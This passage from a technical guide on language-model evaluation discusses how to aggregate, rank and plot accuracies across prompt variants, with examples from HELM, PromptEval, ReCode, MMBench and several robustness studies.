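Llama 3.1 leads only on paraphrases, by 1.2 points. If paraphrases carry less than about 59% of the weight, Llama 3.3 leads no matter how the rest is divided among the other groups. If they carry more than roughly 85%, Llama 3.1 leads. Between those thresholds, the result depends on how the rest is divided. The thresholds assume equal weights within each group, and they would change if the accuracies were measured again on other questions.

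### Dominance in noisy data

Random error can hide dominance or create a false exception. Suppose A is truly one point better than B under each of 20 variants, and each measured difference has a standard error of two points. A then has a 69% chance of scoring higher than B under any one variant. If the errors were independent, A would score higher under all 20 less than once in a thousand tests. Shared items make the errors similar across variants, which raises that chance, but a single narrow loss is still weak evidence against dominance.

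Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use intervals to decide when the data support a winner. They score each model under 16 prompt configurations, combining four wordings with four orders of the answer options, once without worked examples and once with two. They average over wordings and orders, which papers rarely specify when they publish a score, but keep the two settings separate because papers do report "two-shot accuracy" by name. Their intervals are wide enough to cover all the gaps on a benchmark at once with 95% confidence, and they declare a winner only if the same model is clearly ahead in both settings.

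On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaged over both settings, Qwen led by 6.4 points, which doesn't show the reversal. Li and Ni found 16 clear reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and averaging the settings produced a single winner in 15 of them.

Most of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC, its drop disappeared when the two examples were given as earlier chat turns instead of as text before the question, so the reversal there was largely due to one model's trouble with one format. To check for false positives, Li and Ni compared models with themselves, using a different half of the prompt configurations on each side. Their rule produced a false winner in 3.6% of these comparisons, compared with 18.7% for the pooled average.

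### Mean rank and mean win rate

Instead of averaging accuracies, a tester can rank the models under each variant and average the ranks. The closely related *mean win rate*, which the evaluation suite HELM uses, is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over variants. With M models and no ties,

mean win rate = (M − mean rank) ÷ (M − 1)

so the two measures always give the same order. They can combine accuracy with scores in other units, and one variant with enormous differences can't decide the whole ranking. The price is that a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 40. They also need weights, just as averages do. Over the ten variants of the first example, Model A has a mean rank of 1.2 and Model B 1.8, but with equal weights for the two families both have 1.5.

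Ranks have a further problem, which is that a third model can reverse the order of two others. In this invented example, Model E beats Model F under three variants and loses under two:

| | Variants 1 to 3 | Variants 4 and 5 | Average accuracy | Mean rank without G | Mean rank with G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 80% | 70% | 76.0% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Model F | 76% | 74% | 75.2% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
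| Model G | 60% | 72% | 64.8% | | 2.6 |

Without Model G, E has a better mean rank than F. G comes last under the first three variants, but under the other two it ranks between F and E, which moves E down to third. With G included, F has the better mean rank and a win rate of 70% against E's 60%, although neither model's scores have changed. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On a public leaderboard, a developer could improve a model's position by submitting a weak model with the right pattern of mistakes.

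The reversal can't happen if one model dominates the other, because the dominating model ranks at least as well under every variant, whichever other models are included. For other pairs, a report should list the models compared and give their accuracies, or at least how often each model beat each of the others. Average accuracy with fixed weights avoids the reversal, so there is little reason to use ranks instead when all the scores are accuracies.

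### How often perturbations reorder models

Romanou and colleagues ranked their six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each perturbation. A single perturbation changed the order in 63% of cases. They also measured how similar the two orders were with Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over benchmarks. For six models it is

1 − (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ 35

so swapping two neighbours gives 0.94.

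| Perturbation | No worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Freely worded paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Padding with spaces | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Padding with quotation marks | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Padding with newlines | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Swapping all three neighbouring pairs would give 0.83. The values for quotation marks and newlines are lower, so some models moved more than one place on some benchmarks.

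A large loss of accuracy does not always change a ranking. Without worked examples, typos lowered the accuracy of each of the six models by 7 to 9 points, so their order mostly stayed the same. Newlines lowered accuracy by less than 4 points for five of the six models but by about 8 for Llama 3.1 70B, and they changed the rankings the most.

The 63% counts any change, including a swap between two models that were nearly tied. Some of these swaps would also occur if the tester drew new questions and left the prompts alone, but Romanou and colleagues do not report how many. Averaging accuracy over the six multiple-choice benchmarks before ranking makes the order steadier. In the results without worked examples, 6 of the 15 perturbations then change the order, each by swapping only one neighbouring pair. Newlines are not among the six. A ranking on a single benchmark is therefore much more fragile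 than a ranking on the average of several, though the average can hide reversals that matter to someone interested in one subject.

Some ranking reversals are too large to be explained by near-ties. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with free-form answers, Qwen3 32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65.1% to 53.8% on the original questions. Averaged over three groups of perturbations, Qwen trailed by 41.5% to 55.1%, mainly because padding cut its accuracy to 20.5%. Llama was ahead in all three groups, so no weighting of the groups would restore Qwen's lead. But added context raised Llama's score 12 points above its original level, which suggests that the original score understated its ability.

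### Ranks with confidence sets

A ranking can show how much of its order the data support. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, develop a method for leaderboards built from human votes, where people see two models' responses to a prompt and pick the better one. Each model i gets a quality score θᵢ that depends on features of the prompt, such as its length or topic. The chance that people prefer model j to model i is

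e^θⱼ ÷ (e^θⱼ + e^θᵢ)

They estimate the scores from the votes and compute an interval for the difference between each pair of models. If the interval excludes zero, one model is clearly better than the other. A model's *rank confidence set* then runs from one plus the number of clearly better models to M minus the number of clearly worse ones, where M is the total number of models. Among ten models, one with two clearly better and three clearly worse than it could hold any rank from 3 to 7. Pairs whose interval includes zero stay unordered, so the result is a partial order, much like the severity order of combined perturbations.

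For ten models, all since superseded, selected from a dataset of about 140,000 votes, most of the confidence sets for their ranks were wide. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for prompts with only the "problem solving" label, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 8. A few results were clear. Grok-4 came last for a mix of labels typical of complex coding, with a confidence set containing only rank 10. It came first for creative prompts, with a set containing only rank 1, though a single leaderboard would have placed it in the middle.

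In a smaller dataset with five older models, the method separated some models on short prompts. On prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, every model's rank set ran from 1 to 5. Avelar Menendez and colleagues suggest choosing by cost or speed when the votes give no reason to prefer any model.

For most of their sets, the 95% confidence of containing the true rank applies to each set separately. Ten models and ten labels give a hundred sets, so about five could miss the true rank, and a reader who picks out the most striking result is more likely to pick one of those. They also describe a wider set that covers the ranks of all models at once for a given prompt.

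Their prompts differ in topic and length, while the variants in a score table are different forms of the same question, but the method for ranks still applies. For each variant, a tester can compute paired intervals for the differences in accuracy, widen them to cover all pairs of models and all variants, and derive the rank sets. If one model is clearly ahead of another under every variant, the data support dominance. If each is clearly ahead under some variant, neither dominates, and the result to report is the range of weights. Otherwise, the tester needs more items to tell the two cases apart.

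## Plots and curves that need no severity axis

A test with twenty variants and several models produces too many accuracies to compare in a table, so evaluators usually plot them. The obvious plot puts the variants along the horizontal axis and joins their accuracies with a line. The line's shape depends on the order in which the tester listed the variants, even though it looks like a degradation curve.

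Taking the area under this line is worse, because the number depends on the order too. Suppose a model scores 90% in Spanish, 50% in Thai and 70% in Swahili, and the three languages are equally spaced. The usual way to compute the area gives the points at the two ends half the weight of a point in the middle. The mean height of the line is therefore

- Spanish, Thai, Swahili: 90/4 + 50/2 + 70/4 = 65%
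- Thai, Spanish, Swahili: 50/4 + 90/2 + 70/4 = 75%

The three accuracies average 70% in any order. The line also suggests values halfway between Spanish and Thai, where there is nothing to test.

### The quantile curve

To draw a *quantile curve*, the tester computes the accuracy under each of the V variants, sorts the accuracies from lowest to highest, and plots each as a flat step of width 1/V. The horizontal axis shows the share of variants, from 0 to 1, so the curve needs no severity scale. The original order of the variants doesn't affect the curve, and the area under it equals the overall average accuracy.

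As an invented example, a model has these accuracies (%) under 20 prompt formats, already sorted:

39, 55, 62, 66, 68, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75, 76, 76, 77, 78, 79, 80, 81, 83, 85

| Summary | Where to find it on the curve | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Height at 0.5 | 74% |
| 10% quantile | Height at 0.1 | 55% |
| Mean of the worst tenth | Average height from 0 to 0.1 | 47% |
| Overall average | Average height from 0 to 1 | 72% |

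Where two steps meet, the curve has the height of the lower step. The 10% quantile is 55%, so the model scores 55% or less under a tenth of the formats and more under the rest.

The mean of the worst tenth is a *tail average*, which people in finance call conditional value at risk. Here it averages the two lowest accuracies. With 15 variants, a tenth is one and a half variants, so the lowest accuracy gets two thirds of the weight and the next lowest gets one third. With ten variants or fewer, the tail average is the worst-variant accuracy.

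Suppose the lowest accuracy in the example, which is the worst-variant accuracy, falls from 39% to 0%. The tail average falls from 47% to 27.5%, while the 10% quantile stays at 55%. The tail average reflects how bad the worst formats are and the 10% quantile does not, but a scoring bug in one format can still distort the tail average badly. Its advantage over the minimum is that it stabilizes as the tester adds formats from the same source, whereas the minimum can only fall or stay the same.

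A model whose quantile curve is higher everywhere doesn't necessarily dominate the other model. For example, if Model H scores 80% and 60% under two variants and Model J scores 55% and 75%, the sorted accuracies are 60% and 80% for H and 55% and 75% for J. H's curve is five points higher throughout, yet J is 15 points better under the second variant. H is the better choice for someone who is equally likely to meet either variant, and J is better for someone who always meets the second. However, if one model does dominate another, its curve is never lower.

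Random error stretches the curve at both ends. A second curve for the sham variants described earlier (repeated runs of one prompt) shows by how much. If the variants have unequal weights, each step's width should equal its variant's weight.

### Requirements on most variants

The quantile curve sorts the columns of the score table. A tester can also look along the rows and count the items that the model gets right under most variants. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, developed this idea for image classifiers under the name *probabilistic robustness*. They choose a tolerance ρ and count an item as a failure only if a random perturbation causes an error with a probability above ρ. In the terms used here,

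ProbAcc(ρ) = share of items answered correctly under at least 1 − ρ of the variants

With a fixed list of equally likely variants, ProbAcc(0) is all-variants accuracy, and a larger tolerance ρ makes the requirement easier to meet. Models X and Y answer each item correctly under three of four variants, so both score 0% when ρ is below 0.25 and 100% when it is 0.25 or higher. Model Z scores 75% for any ρ below 1.

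Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst case sacrifices ordinary accuracy to protect against a few rare perturbations. They tested training methods by slightly changing every pixel of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For each picture, they drew 100 random perturbations and separately ran an attack that searches for a harmful one.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean pictures | Average over random changes | Right under at least 99% of random changes | Under attack |
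|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| DALE, a worst-case method | 84.83 | 84.69 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| Probabilistically robust training | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Their method scores highest under the 99% requirement and loses hardly any accuracy on clean pictures, but it fails almost completely against the attack. A high ProbAcc is therefore reassuring for a user who phrases questions without trying to cause errors, but it gives no protection against someone who searches for a phrasing that causes them.

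"Most" is also undefined until the tester assigns each perturbation a probability. For pixels, Robey and colleagues treat all changes up to a maximum size as equally likely. Prompt formats and codes have no such simple default. Suppose a model answers an item correctly under 19 layouts and wrongly under one code. The item passes at ρ = 0.05 if all 20 variants are equally likely, but fails if the code has probability 0.10.

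Testers can take the list of variants from a published catalogue such as *perturber* (2026), a software service with 68 named perturbations in 11 families. Each perturbation is defined once so that different studies can apply exactly the same change. The tester still has to choose the probability of each perturbation, for instance by making all 68 equally likely or by giving each family the same total probability.

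### Estimating the quantile curve from a fraction of the runs

A full quantile curve over 100 prompt templates takes 100 times as much computation as an ordinary test. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this with PromptEval, a method that runs only a small share of the cells in the score table and predicts the others.

The program repeatedly takes one of the templates with the fewest runs so far and tests it on one of the least-used questions. This balances the runs across rows and columns. It then fits a formula to the results:

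chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β − θ))

The Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of pupils, gives each template a value θ for how well it works and each question a value β for how hard it is. The program fills the missing cells with the predicted chances of a correct answer, averages each column and sorts the averages into a quantile curve. More elaborate versions calculate θ from features of the template, such as its colons and line breaks, or from an embedding, so that results for one template also affect the estimates for similar ones.

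To check the method, Maia Polo and colleagues collected full score tables for 15 open-weight models, all now superseded, with 100 templates on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They also used the tables published by Mizrahi and colleagues. Their smallest budget was 200 runs, on average 0.81% of the cells for an MMLU subject. With only two questions per template, a template's plain average could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a curve made from such averages would be far too wide. PromptEval estimated the median accurately at this budget, but the 5% and 95% quantiles usually needed more runs. This is a drawback for robustness reports because the low end is often the part of interest.

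The clearest error figures come from an experiment in which Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 versions of the instructions for a judge model that scored four models' responses. They estimated the quantile curve from about 2% of the possible verdicts and measured its average vertical distance from the true curve. Plain averages were off by 6.5 to 7.7 points, the basic Rasch version by 1.7 to 3.1, and the version with embeddings by 1.2 to 1.4. The ranking of the four models changed under 36% of the instruction versions.

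Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for users who know nothing about prompting. This assumes that the templates resemble what users type. If a program generates the templates by shuffling separators, the 5% quantile describes low-end performance on that program's formats and is weak evidence of how novices would fare.

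The formula also assumes that any template that helps on one question helps on all of them, which conflicts with Sadrieh's finding that the good and bad templates often differ between questions. This matters less for column averages, where the differences tend to cancel, but it makes the predicted cells useless for analysing rows. In Model X's table, a perfect fit would put 0.75 in every cell. Treating the cells as independent would give a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of a right answer under all four variants, when the true figure is zero.

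Later papers address related problems. *ProEval* (2026) runs fewer questions, rather than fewer templates, by using earlier results to estimate a score from 1% of a benchmark. On benchmarks new to the method, one version beat random sampling on six of nine datasets. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies to cases where developers tune a prompt and then report the winner's score. Unlike PromptEval, which covers a fixed pool of prompts, its method also accounts for the selection of a winner. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* recommends choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which makes a prompt less likely to win because of lucky results on a few questions.

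### The all-correct-of-k curve

A customer who asks about the same thing several times, in different words each time, needs a right answer every time. The *all-correct-of-k curve* shows how the chance of this falls as the number of wordings k grows. Suppose the model answers an item correctly under c of K variants. There are C(K, k) ways to choose k of the K variants, and C(c, k) of these contain only variants with a right answer. Therefore

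all-correct-of-k = average over items of C(c, k) ÷ C(K, k)

where C(c, k) is zero if k is larger than c. For Models X and Y, c is 3 and K is 4 for every item, so at k = 2 the value is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Quantile curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | Flat at 75% |
| Model Y | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% for the lowest quarter, then 100% |
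| Model Z | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | Flat at 75% |

The curve starts at the overall average and ends at all-variants accuracy. It separates Z from the other two models but, unlike the quantile curve, can't separate X from Y. For a given average, the curve is highest when the model fails the same items under every variant, which makes the curve flat, as for Z. It is lowest when every item fails under the same number of variants, as for X and Y.

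An evaluator can also compare tests of different sizes by reading their curves at the same k, provided the variants come from the same source.

The formula comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, where it estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports such a curve for a 32-billion-parameter model on retail tasks. The curve falls from 81.6% at k = 1 to 56.1% at k = 4. If every task had the same 81.6% chance of success, the value at k = 4 would be 44%, so the model must solve some tasks much more reliably than others.

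Unlike variants, repeated attempts are independent draws from one model's behaviour. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a similar transfer, in which evaluators apply a formula meant for independent attempts to the test cases of a single program. The all-correct formula doesn't need independence for a fixed list of variants, because it averages over every possible subset of the list. The result then applies only to that list, unless the tester drew the K variants at random from a larger, defined set.

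Some evaluators use (c ÷ K)^k instead. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does so because the subset formula gives zero whenever c is below k, even if the agent sometimes succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that this substitute is too high on average and corresponds to drawing the same run more than once. For variants, that would mean counting one wording as several. Model X would score 32% at k = 4, although it gets no item right under all four variants.

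The subset formula's values for a single item are erratic. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for which the formula gives 2.2% at k = 8, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. One more success in the 10 trials would have raised the formula's value to 20%, and two more to 100%. Averaging over several hundred items removes most of this noise.

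The curve falls for any model whose answers vary at random. Only the gap between this curve and the same curve for sham variants is therefore evidence that the model is sensitive to form.

### Performance profiles

Quantile curves don't show which model did better under which variant. *Performance profiles* keep part of this information by comparing each model with the best one under each variant. Dolan and Moré devised them in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002) to compare solvers, programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. For each problem, they divide each solver's running time by that of the fastest solver. A solver's profile shows the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ, for every τ ≥ 1. The height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and the height at the far right is the share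 it solved.

In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, a solver called LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems. Its median ratio was 1, compared with 2.4 for another solver, MINOS, but its upper quartile was 13.9, compared with 4.3 for MINOS. LOQO therefore looks better by the median, and MINOS by the upper quartile. Dolan and Moré use such cases to argue for showing the whole curve.

*Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) notes that other measures can replace time. Error rates would work for language models, but a model with no errors would make the divisor zero. Using each model's gap in points to the best model avoids this. In the earlier example, Model A scored 80% under eight typo variants and 60% under two encodings, while Model B scored 76% and 70%. The table gives the profiles of A and B when only those two are compared, and again when a third model is added that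 scores 90% on typos and 50% on encodings.

| Share of variants within … of the best model | 0 points | 4 points | 10 points | 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, compared with B only | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Model B, compared with A only | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A, with the third model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Model B, with the third model | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

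When only A and B are compared, A is usually the better model, but B is never more than four points behind. Adding the third model reverses both statements, though the accuracies of A and B have not changed. Performance profiles therefore have the same weakness as mean ranks.

Dolan and Moré show that changing the results on one of n problems moves a profile up or down by at most 1/n. With 20 variants, a bug in one variant can therefore move a model's profile by at most five percentage points.

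### Perturbed accuracy against reference accuracy

If a test has a reference version, a scatter plot can show whether a model's score drops more than the scores of other models of similar ability. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two classifiers, one that falls from 80% on standard pictures to 75% on a new set, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both sets, but it leads by only one point on the new pictures, which is less than its ten-point lead on the standard ones would suggest.

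Taori and colleagues plot each model as a point, with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the new pictures on the vertical axis. They fit a line to ordinary models, those trained without any special method for robustness. A model's height above or below this line is its *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = perturbed accuracy − the accuracy that the line predicts from the reference accuracy

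They fit the line on a log-odds scale, which replaces an accuracy a with ln(a ÷ (1 − a)). This lets the expected drop shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose the line subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds. It predicts 70.8% for the classifier that starts at 80% and 84.5% for the one that starts at 90%, so their effective robustness is 4.2 and −8.5 points.

The study covered 204 classifiers. The line fitted almost perfectly on a set of photographs collected to replicate the original ImageNet test. Most methods advertised as making models more robust did not lift them above the lines for natural changes of this kind. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, which were only one or two points above.

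A model above the line loses less accuracy than others with the same reference accuracy usually do, but it may still perform poorly. On a test with neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to resist attacks on pixels had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on average, but those built on ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower on the hardest frames than the same network with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this difference in perturbed accuracy, and consider a method useful only if both numbers are positive.

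*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) suggests that the line appears because accurate models get right most of what weaker models get right. If they do, the models' accuracies on two test sets must lie close to a line, unless the change between the sets is very large. A model far from the line may therefore be succeeding on unusual items, so its score table is worth examining more closely.

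The trend doesn't always hold. ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 network misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that the trend bends sharply there at ResNet-50's accuracy. Weaker models scored close to chance, and accuracy rose quickly among stronger ones. A tester who selects perturbations because they hurt one language model could produce a similar bend. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that the lines predicted the results of low-accuracy models poorly on some test sets.

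For language models, the harder problem is deciding which models count as ordinary, since their training differs widely and developers rarely describe it in full. Eight models, as in *Brittlebench*, are also too few to fit a reliable line. Even without a line, readers can compare models with almost the same reference accuracy, whose points lie one above the other on the plot. In the results of Romanou and colleagues, Qwen3 8B and Claude Opus 4.5 have reference accuracies of 78.5% and 78.6%, but they score 62.0% and 76.8% under the worst padding.

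The vertical axis should show the perturbed accuracy, not the drop in accuracy. If a model's reference score is too high by luck, its drop is too large by the same amount, so a plot of drops can make accurate models look fragile when they aren't.

Ackerman and colleagues plotted original accuracy against the average absolute value of Cohen's h. The most accurate models, such as Llama3-Instruct 70B, were only moderately stable, and Flan-T5-XXL was the most stable. But on PopQA, Flan-T5-XXL answered few questions correctly even before perturbation, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

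### Dot plots, heatmaps and radar charts

For up to about 30 variants, a dot plot is usually the best place to start. Each variant has a labeled row, in which each model has a dot at its accuracy and a bar for the confidence interval. No line joins the dots. The tester can group the rows by family and sort them within each family by average accuracy over all models. Sorting by a single model's accuracy would make that model's dots descend smoothly and the other models' dots look erratic. When comparing two models, the dots should show the difference in accuracy under each variant, with a paired interval.

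Box plots save space when there are many models to compare. Each box covers the middle half of a model's variant accuracies, with a line at the median, so it summarizes the model's quantile curve. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses one box per model to show accuracy across paraphrases on six benchmarks, and finds that the models' ranking stays mostly the same although their accuracies change. A box based on five variants looks as reliable as one based on 500, so a tester with few variants should plot each variant's accuracy as a dot.

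A heatmap shows the score table with a dark cell for each right answer and a light one for each wrong answer. Model X appears as a light diagonal, Y as a light column and Z as a light row. A table with 500 items and 20 variants fits on a page. Sorting the rows by the number of right answers and the columns by accuracy makes patterns easier to find. Reordering can change the area under a line, but it doesn't change any number in the heatmap. A column that is light for every model suggests a scoring bug or a broken template, and a row that is light for every model suggests a wrong answer key or a very hard question.

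Radar charts are common in reports on language models, and they bring back the fault of the joined line. They put each variant on a spoke, mark the accuracy as a distance from the centre and connect the marks to form a polygon. The space between two spokes has no meaning, as *On Defining Chart Types Boundaries* (2026) points out, but it takes up most of the picture. With n equally spaced spokes, the area is

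½ × sin(360° ÷ n) × (sum of the products of neighbouring accuracies)

Suppose a model scores 90% under two variants and 30% under two others. On a radar chart with four axes, the polygon's area is half the sum of the products of adjacent scores. The area is 7,200 if the two high scores are next to each other and 5,400 if high and low scores alternate, so reordering the axes can make the same results look a third larger. Area also exaggerates differences, since doubling every accuracy quadruples the area.

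Weighting the values by widening the angles between spokes has the same problem. *Petal-X* (2024) calls the area of such a chart "heavily dependent on the order of the axes" and replaces the polygon with separate petals, each with an area proportional to weight times value. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) uses the origami plot, which adds auxiliary spokes between the real ones so that each value contributes the same area regardless of its position. Both fixes work, but the total area then shows only a sum of the values, which a report can print as one number. The individual accuracies are easier to read from a dot plot.

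### Choosing a plot

| Question | Plot | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Under which variants does the model do badly? | Dot plot with intervals | Whether the same items fail each time |
| How low does accuracy go, and under what share of variants? | Quantile curve | Which variants are the bad ones |
| How likely is a right answer under several forms of the same question? | All-correct-of-k curve | Whether a few variants cause most of the failures |
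| Do failures cluster in certain items or variants? | Heatmap | Small differences between models |
| How often is a model the best, and how far behind is it otherwise? | Performance profile | Whether even the best model is any good |
| Does a model lose more than others of similar ability? | Scatter plot against the reference | Anything, if there is no reference version |

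## What language model evaluation suites compute and publish

An evaluation suite packages benchmarks with shared code for prompting, scoring and summarising. The suite's rule for combining scores across variants determines the figure most readers see. PromptRobust publishes a drop rate, Brittlebench publishes a share of variance, and PromptEval publishes estimated quantiles. Other suites take the lowest score across each item's variants, give a range, or list each variant's score separately.

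### HELM with and without perturbations

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). It has 16 core scenarios, each a task with a dataset, and measures robustness in 14 of them. The other two are summarisation tasks, where it is hard to specify how a perturbation should change the ideal output. The perturbations are mild and occur often in real use, such as changed capitalisation and common misspellings.

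HELM robustness = average over items of the lowest score among the original and its perturbed versions

With right-or-wrong scoring, HELM's robustness score is all-variants accuracy. It can never exceed accuracy, because the original always counts as one of the versions. For two datasets, HELM also uses contrast sets, which are edited questions whose correct answer differs from the original's. They test whether a model changes its answer when it should. Because a variant keeps the original's correct answer, these edited questions are not variants in the sense used here.

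About a year after the robustness score was introduced, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) dropped the perturbations behind it because the first suite's simple robustness measures had correlated well with accuracy. *HELM Lite* also cut the number of random selections of worked examples from three to one.

The correlation between accuracy and robustness only partly justifies leaving out the robustness score. A model that gets few original questions right must have a low robustness score, since that score includes the originals, and this alone produces some correlation. Correlation also doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are. If every model lost exactly 20 points under perturbation, the correlation would be perfect, but a leaderboard without the robustness score would not show that loss. The correlation is a better reason when the goal is to rank models, because a second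 score that gives the same order adds little. However, it was measured on models from 2022 with mild perturbations, and Brittlebench has since found that padding with newlines often changes the order of models on individual benchmarks.

HELM's later general leaderboard has no robustness score either. In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) tested 22 models on five scenarios, using one prompt template per scenario. MMLU-Pro had no official template for the setting they wanted, so they used the one for GPQA. They also adjusted the program that extracts answers, because models wrapped the requested sentence in bold type or mathematical notation. They rank models by mean score over the five scenarios instead of HELM's earlier mean win rate, because the win rate depends on which other models are included and tiny differences can reverse ranks.

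Their comparison with other leaderboards shows how much a single-format score can depend on who runs the test:

| MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | HELM | Open LLM Leaderboard | MMLU-Pro's own leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 47.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.3 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 44.0 | 38.7 | 56.3 |

Llama leads Qwen by 8.6 points on HELM and trails it by 8.8 on the benchmark's own leaderboard. These gaps can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because HELM used only 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 questions and ran compressed versions of the Llama and Qwen models, and the publishers may score answers differently. But a reader who saw only one of the three columns couldn't tell that the order depends on the set-up.

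HELM publishes every prompt and every response, so anyone can rescore the answers or build a score table from them, though only for the versions that HELM ran. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the suite since June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards will receive no new evaluations. Unless the policy changes, a robustness score will not return to the leaderboards.

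### Strict minimums for code

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) take a worst case within each programming problem. They wrote more than 30 transformations in four categories, which change the docstring (the plain-English description of what a function should do), the function's name, the syntax of half-written code, or its layout. One renames find_char_long to findCharLong, and another turns a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop. Each transformation produces s randomly perturbed versions of a prompt, with s = 5 in the main results. Generated code is correct if it passes the problem's tests.

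With one answer per prompt, the three measures are:

- *Robust Pass* = share of problems solved in every perturbed version
- *Robust Drop* = (share solved originally − Robust Pass) ÷ share solved originally
- *Robust Relative* = share solved originally but not in every perturbed version, plus share not solved originally but solved in at least one perturbed version

Robust Drop is the performance drop rate calculated with a worst-case score as the perturbed score. Robust Pass leaves out the original prompt, so it can exceed ordinary accuracy, which HELM's robustness score cannot.

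Each measure favours a different model. These are the results of three models with 6 billion parameters, all long obsolete, on the 164 problems of HumanEval with perturbed docstrings:

| | Solved originally | Robust Pass | Robust Drop | Robust Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B-mono | 26.2% | 10.4% | 60.5% | 27.4% |
| InCoder-6B | 15.2% | 6.7% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| GPT-J-6B | 12.2% | 3.7% | 70.0% | 11.0% |

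CodeGen has the best Robust Pass, InCoder the best Robust Drop and GPT-J the best Robust Relative. Wang and colleagues conclude that the CodeGen models do not generalise robustly, because InCoder and GPT-J do better on the two relative measures. The counts give this conclusion little support. CodeGen lost 26 of 43 problems and InCoder lost 14 of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-J's answers changed least often because it solved so few problems in any version.

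The subscript in the measure's full name, RP₅@1, is also easy to misread, because it counts the versions of each transformation, not all the prompts a model must solve. In the main tables, a model must solve all five versions of *every* transformation in the category. For the ten docstring transformations, that means up to 50 prompts per problem. If 1% of those prompts, at random, were unsolvable, a model that solved every other prompt would have a Robust Pass of about 61% (0.99⁵⁰).

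The validity check can't rule out damage on that scale. Five people familiar with Python compared perturbed prompts with their originals, and for 90% of the pairs, at least three judged that the meaning was exactly the same. A problem may still be solvable after a slight change in meaning, but the check would have to be much stricter to support a minimum over 50 prompts.

Wang and colleagues plot Robust Drop and Robust Relative for s from 1 to 10, and they recommend s = 5 as a compromise between compute and strictness. The losses grow with s and begin to level off. This plot is closely related to the all-correct-of-k curve and needs no severity scale. Wang and colleagues have released their code and perturbed datasets, so others can rerun the test on new models and keep the result for each problem.

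A follow-up, *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), keeps five perturbed versions of each prompt but adds a partial-case pass, which requires only some of them to succeed rather than all. This is the idea behind probabilistic robustness, with the tolerance given as a number of versions.

### Rotated answer options

*MMBench* (2023) is a multiple-choice test for models that process pictures as well as text. Its CircularEval method presents a question with N options N times, shifting the options by one place each time. The question counts as solved only if the model picks the right option every time. This guards against lucky guesses and models that favour a particular letter.

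The tester can stop at the first wrong answer, since the question already counts as failed. This saves money but leaves gaps in the score table. Readers can't compute the average or the spread from it, because the skipped cells are mostly for difficult questions.

CircularEval is stricter for questions with more options. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering correctly on each pass would solve 81% of two-option questions, 66% of four-option questions and 48% of seven-option questions. *MangaUB* (2024), a test on comics with up to seven options, therefore adds a second score, which counts a question as correct if the right answer is the model's single most frequent answer over all passes.

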